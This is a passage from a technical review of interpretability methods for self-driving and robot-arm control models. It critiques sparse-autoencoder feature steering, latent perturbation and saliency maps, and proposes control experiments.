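The correlations for displacement and braking look much better than the sign matches, probably because a few strong features agree well while many weak ones don't. For curvature, guessing the sign from the recordings would be wrong more often than right. So "monotonic" is justified for the best features, but a feature's effect is "predictable" only after someone has amplified the feature and seen the result.

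Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers chose the scenes. They amplified each feature in the 64 scenes, out of more than 106,000, where it was already most active. Adding up to two spreads there probably pushes the feature beyond almost any value it takes on real images. The edits instead add something the scene lacked, such as a stop sign on a street that had none. The two measurements therefore use different scenes and cover different ranges of the same feature, and amplifying a feature already at its peak may have a quite different effect from first activating it.

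A more direct experiment would use the edited picture. If the planner stops for the edited red light, the investigator could reset one feature at a time to its value for the original green light and check whether the car drives on. This would test which features carried the effect of the edit, using only values that the planner produced for a picture. The investigator would still need to watch for dormant pathways. Gagvani and colleagues only amplified features, so their results don't show what happens when a feature is reduced or removed.

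The features did improve the planner slightly. When a small network used them to correct the estimated errors of the 50 trajectories, the average distance from the recorded trajectory fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. With the original activations instead, it fell by 2.74%, or about 4 centimetres. A difference of a centimetre is weak evidence that the sparse form makes information more accessible, and it has little bearing on whether the individual features explain anything.

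### Three features set to zero

Motzkus and Bernhard removed features instead of amplifying them. Their main model, GTRS, scores many candidate trajectories and picks the best, with separate outputs for criteria such as collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. The sparse autoencoder sits directly before these outputs, so removing a feature changes which candidate the model picks but not the set of candidates.

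Setting three features to zero, numbers 177, 59 and 71, had these effects on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives:

| Score (1 is best) | All features intact | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding collisions it would have caused | 0.918 | 0.972 |
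| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The overall score is also higher than the 0.524 that the original model scored without a sparse autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the change replaces risky trajectories with more moderate ones, which is consistent with the 0.10 drop in progress.

They chose feature 177 because their analysis showed that it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also had a strong influence. That is a sensible way to find candidates, but the paper reports no control in which random features were set to zero. Such a control matters a lot here because versions of the sparse autoencoder with the same basic design already differed by 0.13 in the overall score, from 0.418 to 0.552, with no features removed. The gain of 0.096 is within the range that small disturbances of the same activations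 can produce.

With 256 features, there are about 2.8 million possible sets of three, but testing 200 random sets would show how unusual the gain is. The sets should be about as active as the chosen three, because removing features that are nearly always at 0 would make the comparison too easy. If only one or two sets did as well, the analysis would have found something specific. If 40 did, the planner might improve whenever something disturbs its preference for fast trajectories. Another useful comparison would be to leave every feature unchanged and favour slower trajectories among the highest-scoring ones. If this also raised the score to about 0.59, the gain would be weak evidence of what features 177, 59 and 71 represent.

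The study also examined a group of features that respond to a car ahead. They influence the collision outputs, as expected, but feature 58 also influences the traffic light output. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a close car in front often means both cars are approaching a junction or a light. This would be a case of causal confusion, as with the braking model that relied on the dashboard light.

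The link inside the network is probably real, because the researchers measured it by setting each feature to its average value and recording the change in the output. Its size is less clear, because their method keeps every link that exceeds a fixed fraction of the strongest link to the same output. Each output therefore gets at least one link, even if all the effects are tiny. The relative threshold in the 2024 tool had the same weakness. The link also doesn't show that the car makes mistakes at traffic lights. The traffic-light score was almost perfect both before and after the three features were removed, and scenes without lights also get the maximum score.

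Motzkus and Bernhard say they aim to improve closed-loop behaviour, although elsewhere they call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. NAVSIM rates the planned trajectory against recorded traffic. It can show that a plan would leave the road, but it can't show how the model would react to the new camera view after its first unusual move. Gagvani and colleagues' results are also entirely open loop.

### Robot arms that act on the changed output

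The closed-loop evidence comes mainly from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and output the arm's movements. Researchers can run them in a simulator, change a feature while the arm is moving, and see whether the soup ends up in the basket.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied the model π0.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They averaged one layer's activations over all parts of the image and instruction at each moment, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the averages. To steer the arm, they added a multiple of one feature's direction to the original activations. This shifts the activations as amplifying the feature in the code would, but avoids the reconstruction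 error. They applied the change from the tenth time step until the end of the run.

The paper reports results for two features, each tested on three tasks. Feature 128 normally becomes active when the gripper is above an object, just before it grasps. When this feature was raised, the arm approached the object and then hovered above it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the arm carries an object, and grows stronger near the destination. When it was raised, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in the soup task it pushed the basket out of the way.

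Both results fit the names that the researchers had given the features beforehand, which is better evidence than a name chosen after seeing the effect. However, the paper describes the behaviour only in words, without success rates, and reports no control runs with a random vector of the same length. The hovering result needs this control more. Grasping requires more precision than approaching, so many disturbances might let the arm reach the object and then spoil the grasp. If a random disturbance produced hovering in half of all runs, three runs would all show it one time in eight. Going directly to the destination without the object is harder to explain as general disruption.

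Swann and colleagues acknowledge that raising many of the features with a clear pattern of activity had little or no predictable effect. On their project page, they add that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single concept. They also checked whether features survive retraining, which takes much less computation here than with a VAE because only the sparse autoencoder has to be retrained. For one run of the robot, the most active features reappeared with similar timing in autoencoders trained from other random seeds.

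Most of the features also seem to describe particular recordings. Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a simple classifier to label the rest. The classifier labelled only 32 of the layer's 2,044 active features as general. With more varied training data from real homes and laboratories, the number rose to 104 of 2,046. The classifier makes mistakes. For example, it labelled as memorised a feature that marks the arm's starting position in 73% of all runs. Still, the two steering results concern features from a small minority.

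In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide the success rates and controls missing from the earlier study. They tested six robot models in more than 420,000 runs, mostly in simulation. Setting a single feature to zero had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information.

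The differences between models were large. At most layers of the network that generates movements for π0.5, at least 40% of the combinations lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. For three of the other models, the figure was below 10% at almost every layer. Anyone who claims that "switching off a feature breaks the policy" therefore has to name the model and the layer.

Grant and colleagues found that passing the activations of π0.5 through a sparse autoencoder trained on averages cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though they perturbed no features and the autoencoder preserved more than 95% of the variance. The model plans 50 movements at once and has a separate activation vector for each. Averaging these vectors makes them easy to reconstruct but removes the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and letting go. An autoencoder that handled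 each vector separately kept the success rate at 81%. If the researchers had switched off a feature in the averaged version and seen the robot fail, the failure would have come from the autoencoder rather than the feature.

Adding the reconstruction to the existing activations as a correction, instead of replacing them with it, eliminated this collapse in three of the models. That is a good reason to prefer Swann and colleagues' additive method in closed-loop tests.

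### Object or place

Robot features are also hard to name because objects tend to appear in the same positions throughout the training data. A feature that sends the arm to the basket might represent the basket or a point on the table. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't distinguish the two, and they replaced whole activation vectors instead. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them at every time step while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. Excluding near-ties, the arm's movements resembled the recorded task more than the new one in 99.6% of comparisons. The robot completed the new task in only 2.6% of runs.

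They repeated the test on a real robot arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy into a bowl:

| Condition | Performed the stacking task when told to move the toy | Performed the toy task when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations inserted | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing inserted | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

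The last row shows that a large disturbance alone is not enough to make the robot do the other task. In another 50 trials, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the insertion, the arm reached for the recorded position every time and sometimes closed on empty air, whereas without it the arm followed the object.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores its movements as absolute positions, but their experiment shows only what the last layers contain. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that generate the movements, at all 50 positions and every time step. Little of the new scene can still reach the output at that point, so the procedure is close to replaying the recorded commands. Nearly any robot would then reach for the old position, even one whose earlier layers represent the object and not the place.

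Despite their doubts, a single-feature test could still address the question. An investigator could move the basket 15 centimetres, raise feature 1902 and watch where the arm goes. If the arm goes to the basket's new position, "destination" is a fair name for the feature. If it goes to the old position, the feature represents a fixed location, and an explanation such as "the arm moved left because of the basket" would be wrong.

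Linear methods are an alternative to sparse features when labels are available. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues look for directions in the activations that correspond to known quantities. Grant and colleagues report that small corrections along such directions changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose. With these methods, nobody has to name a feature afterwards, but they can only find quantities that someone has thought to label.

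### What happens when the output changes the next image

In closed loop, a small effect on one command can fade or grow. Suppose amplifying a feature moves a car 2 centimetres to the left in each tenth of a second. In open loop, that is all the investigator can measure. The position after five seconds depends on how the model responds to being off centre:

| Response to being off centre | Offset after 5 seconds |
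|---|---|
| Removes 10% of the offset at each step | 20 cm |
| Doesn't react | 1 m |
| Adds 5% to the offset at each step | 4.2 m |

In the first case, the model corrects most of the disturbance, and the car stays well within its lane. The last case can occur when a model was trained on few images from off-centre positions and steers worse the further the car drifts.

Feedback also makes it harder to interpret a result of zero. If switching off a feature leaves a robot's success rate unchanged, other features may have supplied the same information, as Grant and colleagues suggest, or the arm may have moved wrongly at first and then corrected itself after the next camera image. The success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a clumsy run that ends with the soup in the basket counts the same as a smooth one. To separate them, the investigator can run the altered model on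 recorded images without letting it move the arm. If its commands change, feedback has cancelled the effect on the success rate. If they don't, the model had other sources for the information or never used the feature.

Small effects can also grow suddenly when a task depends on a single event. A gripper that closes 1 centimetre too far to the left may miss the can. Every later image then shows an empty gripper, and the rest of the run has little in common with the original. Most of that difference results from the missed grasp, so the investigator can't attribute the later movements directly to the feature. Comparing the first few commands, before the images diverge, measures the direct effect better.

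Hovering could sustain itself. Feature 128 becomes active when the camera shows an object centred below the gripper, and raising it keeps the gripper in that position, where the camera image would activate the feature even without the perturbation. Swann and colleagues kept the perturbation on until the end of each run, so their results don't show how much of the hovering came from the added vector and how much from the view it produced. Switching the perturbation off after a few seconds would help distinguish the two. If the arm then picks up the object, the added vector was holding it back. If it continues to hover, the perturbation has moved the robot into a position that the model can't leave by itself.

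## Comparison with saliency maps

Saliency maps explain a command in terms of pixels in the camera image rather than coordinates in a latent code. Researchers make these maps in several ways, and the meaning of a bright pixel depends on the method.

### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. For each pixel, it gives the change in the command per unit change in that pixel's value, and one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) explain in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that such maps are often hard to interpret because the pixel changes that affect the output most tend to form patterns that have no physical meaning and don't appear in real images.

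For NVIDIA's PilotNet, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, used the network's activations instead of its gradient:

1. Average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which gives one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the top layer's map to the size of the map below it, with all the enlargement weights set to 1.
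3. Multiply the two maps pixel by pixel.
4. Repeat this down to the camera image, then scale the result to between 0 and 1.

A region of the map stays bright only if every layer is active there. In the published examples, lane lines, the bases of cars and the grass beside an unmarked road are bright, while a nearly horizontal crosswalk line stays dark. The calculation doesn't use the steering command, so the map can't show by itself that the bright regions influence the steering.

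Greydanus and colleagues wanted image changes that mean something to a viewer, so they blur one small patch at a time and run the agent again. If I is the current frame, A a blurred copy and M a mask that fades from 1 at the centre of the patch to 0 around it, the altered frame is

I × (1 − M) + A × M.

A saliency map can be made by blurring one patch of the frame at a time and setting the map's brightness there to half the squared change in the agent's action scores. With frames of 80 × 80 pixels and a patch every 5 pixels, one map takes 256 runs. For a steering network, squaring exaggerates the differences and removes the sign. If blurring the van changes the command by 0.010 and blurring the lane marking changes it by 0.005, the van appears four times as bright for twice the change, and the map doesn't show which of them steers the car left.

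Blurring mainly removes information about where things are. A plain stretch of wet road looks almost the same when blurred, so it stays dark on the map even if the network steers differently on wet roads. A region can also stay dark because the network gets the same information from elsewhere. In Pong, the map hardly marked the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the ball's path is predictable enough to need little attention in each frame. But their agent has a memory and they blur only the current frame, so the agent could still use the ball's position in earlier frames.

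Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the map into the steering network. Their encoder reduces an 80 × 160-pixel image to a 10 × 20 grid with 64 numbers at each position. At every time step, the network assigns the 200 positions attention weights that add up to 1, and these weights form the map. The network then multiplies each position's numbers by its weight and uses the result to steer.

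A region with a high attention weight may not affect the steering. The network may have to attend to a bush to distinguish it from a road sign, even if the bush then has no effect on the output. Kim and Canny therefore add a causal filter. They sample 500 points according to the attention weights, group nearby points into blobs, black out one blob at a time in the camera image, and keep only the blobs that affect the steering. The filter removed 62% of the blobs on one driving dataset and 58% on another, so a viewer who trusted the unfiltered map would have been wrong about most of them.

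The paper describes the filter's criterion both as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy. If the criterion is loss of accuracy, the filter may also remove some real influences. Suppose the driver's command is −0.010, the network outputs −0.008, and covering a shadow changes the output to −0.010. The network used the shadow, but the filter would discard it because covering it improves accuracy.

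Adding attention did not clearly make steering less accurate. On one dataset, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, compared with 2.54 and 2.58 for two networks without it. Replacing the convolutional network with a VAE did seem to make steering less accurate.

### Testing the marked regions

Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet's saliency map by moving the pixels it marked. They widened the salient regions by 30 pixels and treated the rest of the image as background. They shifted the salient regions, the background or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering across 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

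Shifting the widened regions gives good evidence that they contain most of what PilotNet steers by, but weaker evidence that the map is precise. After widening, a single marked pixel becomes a patch about 61 pixels across. The researchers chose the amount of widening by trial and don't report how much of the image the regions covered. If they covered most of the road, any method that marks lane edges might pass the same test. Shifting equally large regions chosen by an edge detector would show whether the map does better. It might, since it left the dark crosswalk line unmarked and an edge detector would probably have marked it.

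More recent work trains a separate network to draw the map. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents VisionMask, which produces one map for each possible action. During training, the unaltered agent receives only the pixels that the map highlights, with the background filling the rest. Training favours small maps that lead the agent to choose the same action as it does with the full image. When the agent receives only the pixels that the map doesn't highlight, it should favour no action over the others.

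Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. One measure is how often the agent repeats its action when it sees only the highlighted pixels. Another, insertion, adds pixels to an empty image, starting with the brightest on the map, and averages the probability of the original action along the way. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so lower values are better. The results for the game Super Mario Bros and a simple highway simulation were:

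| Measure (%) | VisionMask | Best value among the other five | Blurring patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario: same action | 95.9 | 92.2 | 16.9 |
| Mario: insertion | 67.6 | 49.0 | 20.2 |
| Mario: deletion | 20.4 | 18.9 | 56.4 |
| Highway: same action | 98.1 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Highway: insertion | 25.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| Highway: deletion | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.9 |

VisionMask is well ahead on two of the measures in Mario, but its lead in the highway task is tiny and reported without error margins. The comparison also favours VisionMask because its training directly rewards getting the agent to repeat its action. Blurring tests each patch separately, so the bright patches, shown together, may not be enough for the agent to repeat its action.

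The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. When Zuo and colleagues filled them with black instead of the background in Mario, the insertion score worsened from 67.5 to 51.7, while the deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8. Both versions include images unlike any the agent saw in training, so these measures have the same problem as a latent step that leaves the data distribution.

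In a user study, 63 people saw nine situations with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agent's decisions. The researchers describe no comparison group and no test of participants' understanding. Satisfaction and understanding can differ, as they did in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues.

### The chain rule

For a control model with a latent code, the gradient map and latent perturbation are mathematically related. If y is the command, c the controller and xₚ the value of pixel p, the chain rule gives

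∂y/∂xₚ = Σⱼ (∂c/∂zⱼ) × (∂zⱼ/∂xₚ).

For each pixel, a saliency map multiplies the controller's sensitivity to each latent coordinate by that coordinate's sensitivity to the pixel, then adds up the products over all 32 coordinates. Latent perturbation estimates only the controller's sensitivity to the coordinates.

Suppose the command is 3z₁ + 0.1z₂, where z₁ is the average of 400 lane pixels and z₂ is the value of a single pixel in a traffic light:

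| | Lane (z₁) | Traffic light (z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Command per unit of the coordinate | 3 | 0.1 |
| Coordinate per unit of one pixel | 1/400 | 1 |
| Brightness of one pixel on the map | 0.0075 | 0.1 |
| Map summed over the region | 3 | 0.1 |

On the gradient map, the traffic light pixel is about 13 times as bright as a lane pixel. In the latent test, z₁ scores 30 times as high as z₂ when both are moved by the same amount. Both results are correct. The map shows which single pixel would change the command most if it became slightly brighter, and the latent scores show which coordinate would change the command most for the same size of step.

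One compromise is to sum the map over a region, as in the last row. That works here because all 400 lane pixels push the command in the same direction and tend to brighten together. If they varied independently, each with a spread of 1, their average would have a spread of only 1/√400 = 0.05. A step of one population spread would then change the command by 0.15 for the lane and 0.1 for the light, so the lane's advantage would nearly disappear.

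Multiplying each pixel's change by the saliency map's value at that pixel and adding up the products gives the approximate effect on the command. When a latent coordinate moves, the decoder shows how each pixel changes. The sum should then match the effect measured by latent perturbation, at least for small steps, provided that the encoder would turn the changed image back into the changed code.

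A mismatch can reveal a misnamed coordinate. In the earlier example, an investigator named coordinate 7 "sunlight", although the steering was responding to a distant cyclist. On a gradient map, the cyclist's pixels would be bright and the road would be dark, because the road's effects through coordinates 7 and 12 cancel. Multiplying the decoder's changes by the map would give 0 instead of the measured −0.003.

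An investigator can also map a single coordinate by computing ∂zⱼ/∂xₚ for every pixel. The map shows which parts of the image the encoder gets the coordinate's value from, and computing it doesn't require the decoder. For coordinate 7, the map would highlight both the road and the cyclist, which would be a reason to doubt the name "sunlight".

Gradient maps can miss influences that latent steps detect. Suppose a coordinate records whether a van is present, and the encoder computes it by applying the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to a score s. When the van is clearly visible, s might be 8, so the coordinate is almost exactly 1 and its slope with respect to s is only 0.0003. If the command changes by 3 per unit of the coordinate, the gradient of the command with respect to s is about 0.001, and the van appears nearly black on the map. But a latent step that lowers the coordinate from 1 to 0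 changes the command by 3. The map misses this because the gradient measures only the effect of tiny pixel changes, which can't make a clearly visible van disappear.

### Maps of untrained networks

A saliency map should change if the network it explains changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this for image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones in steps, from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after each step. The second retrains the network on randomly shuffled labels. The network can memorise these, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images, but it does no better than chance on new images. If its map looks the same as the one from the network trained on the true labels, the map doesn't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

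Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network to produce sharper pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even after every layer had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

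Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. After researchers randomised several blocks of layers, these methods' maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline. The correlation between the absolute values of the maps before and after randomisation stayed high, but the correlation between signed values fell to about 0 almost immediately. The outline remained visible because the image is part of the calculation. If white lane paint has a brightness of 0.9 and the road 0.1, multiplying by random gradients of similar size makes the paint nine times as bright as the road on average, so the lane would stand out even on a map of an untrained steering network.

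Other researchers have adopted the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the weight test on its own maps and reports little similarity between the maps from before and after the weights were randomised.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle but dispute the conclusion about guided backpropagation. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map might highlight it too. The maps would then look alike because of the task rather than a fault in the method.

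Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different pixels from an untrained one. In one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods pass on suitable tasks.

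On an empty road, a saliency map could sensibly highlight the lane edges, but an edge detector would find them too, so similar maps before and after randomisation would be hard to interpret. A street with a van, a billboard and a shop front is more informative because only some of those edges should affect the steering.

Some saliency maps for control models would fail the weight-randomisation test because of how they are computed. PilotNet's map uses only the convolutional layers, so randomising the three fully connected layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged. Randomising the output layer of Kim and Canny's network would not change its raw attention map either, because the network computes the attention weights without that layer. Their causal filter would detect the randomisation, since it runs the whole network on an altered image.

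### Claims about game agents

Even a saliency map that depends on the model can lead viewers to the wrong explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers on agents trained by trial and error and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 had additional or more direct experimental support. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

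Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces behind it and scores many points. Some people take a bright region around the tunnel on a saliency map as evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If they are right, moving the tunnel should move the bright region too.

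The researchers changed the state of the game rather than painting over pixels, so the game drew a complete and valid screen. They mirrored the wall of bricks, both alone and together with the ball and paddle, and shifted the bricks sideways by various distances. The bright pattern on the saliency map didn't follow the tunnel, so either the agent hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels or the map didn't reflect that rule.

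The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it only compares saliency maps with each other. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to aim only at that side, in which case the map was right and the viewer generalised too far. Recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel moves would test the behaviour directly.

Latent perturbation needs the same kind of test. If coordinate 7 represents a parked van and the controller steers away from the van, mirroring the street should reverse the coordinate's effect on the steering. If raising coordinate 7 still steers the car left when the van is on the left, the explanation "the car moved away from the van" is wrong, even if the impact score is large.

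### Whether doubts about saliency favour a VAE

Bairouk and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some saliency methods may not reflect how a model works. They therefore propose replacing the convolutional network with a VAE, which they argue should offer a more direct and reliable way to interpret the model's decisions.

The argument omits the methods that passed. Plain gradients and GradCAM did respond to the model, so the results are a reason to avoid certain saliency maps, not all of them. Bairouk and colleagues also attribute the failures to the dataset's characteristics. But the clearest failures were maps that resembled the output of an edge detector on the same image, and an edge detector needs no dataset.

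The randomisation test also applies to the latent-perturbation tool. If an investigator replaced the weights of the 19-neuron controller with random numbers but kept the VAE fixed, the car would steer nonsensically. The impact scores would change because the tool calculates them from the controller's commands. But the difference images and class labels would stay the same, since the tool produces them with only the encoder, the decoder and a separate segmentation network. By the standard used against guided backpropagation, the images and labels therefore fail as explanations of steering.

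That failure is acceptable if the labels only describe what a coordinate represents. It becomes misleading when someone presents a difference image that highlights the road edge as evidence that the controller steers by the road edge, because only the score can support that claim.

Even the scores may depend less on the controller than they seem to, because the encoder alone determines the step of two posterior spreads. In the earlier comparison of step sizes, coordinate B's step was 18 times as long as coordinate A's. After randomisation, A could outrank B only if its slope were more than 18 times as steep. If both slopes are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on 0, B still ranks first about 96% of the time.

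Multiplying a slope by the step length causes the same problem as multiplying a gradient by the image's pixel brightness. An investigator should therefore compare the ranking of all 32 coordinates before and after randomisation. If the rankings are similar, much of the pattern comes from the encoder. Reporting slopes and step lengths separately avoids the problem.

The result of the test with shuffled labels is harder to predict. Bairouk and colleagues train the VAE and the controller together, so shuffling the drivers' commands among the images before training could change the code and its labels, but so could a new random seed. The investigator would have to train several models on the correct commands and several on shuffled ones, then check whether the code's labels differ more between the two groups than within them.

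### The two methods side by side

The main practical differences are:

| | Saliency maps | Latent perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Pixels or patches of the camera image | Only through the decoded picture, which may omit small objects |
| Kind of factor | Can't separate a van from its shadow or colour in the same place | Possible if the coordinate has a reliable name |
| Size of the effect | Depends on the method; often only relative brightness | Change in the command for a stated step |
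| Direction of the effect | Signed gradients give it for each pixel; the PilotNet, blurring and attention maps don't | Left or right |
| Retraining | None for gradients, PilotNet's method or blurring; attention trains with the model; VisionMask needs an extra network | A control model with a latent code, or a separate image generator |
| Cost for one image | One backward pass for gradients; 256 runs of the model for blurring | About 65 runs of a small controller for 32 coordinates |
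| Typical error | Edges that look like causes; influences that stay dark because the information is available elsewhere | Wrong names, mixed factors and codes unlike real ones |

A gradient map is the easiest place to start with an existing control model that has no latent code, and it explains the network that does the driving. If the model already has a code, an investigator can use both methods with little extra work. The map is better at locating small objects, while latent perturbation is better at measuring factors such as road brightness, whose effect is spread thinly over thousands of pixels.

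These advantages follow mostly from how the methods work, not from experiments comparing them. Bairouk and colleagues computed no saliency map for their model, and neither the PilotNet researchers nor Kim and Canny perturbed a latent code, so none of these three studies compares the methods on the same control model.

A fair comparison would need a model known to rely on a particular cue. Greydanus and colleagues created such a case by adding pixels to the top of Atari frames that indicated the action an expert was likely to choose, then training agents that could use this hint. For a steering VAE, a researcher could add a small square to every training image and set its brightness according to the driver's command. For a second model, the brightness of the whole road could encode the command instead. The researcher could confirm that each model relies on its cue by checking that it steers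 wrongly when the cue is wrong.

Each observer could then try to identify the cue from either saliency maps or latent perturbation results. Saliency maps should work better for the small square, because the decoder may not draw the square even if the latent code contains it. For road brightness, a saliency map made by blurring patches should show almost nothing, while changing a latent coordinate could reveal both the cue and which way it makes the model steer.
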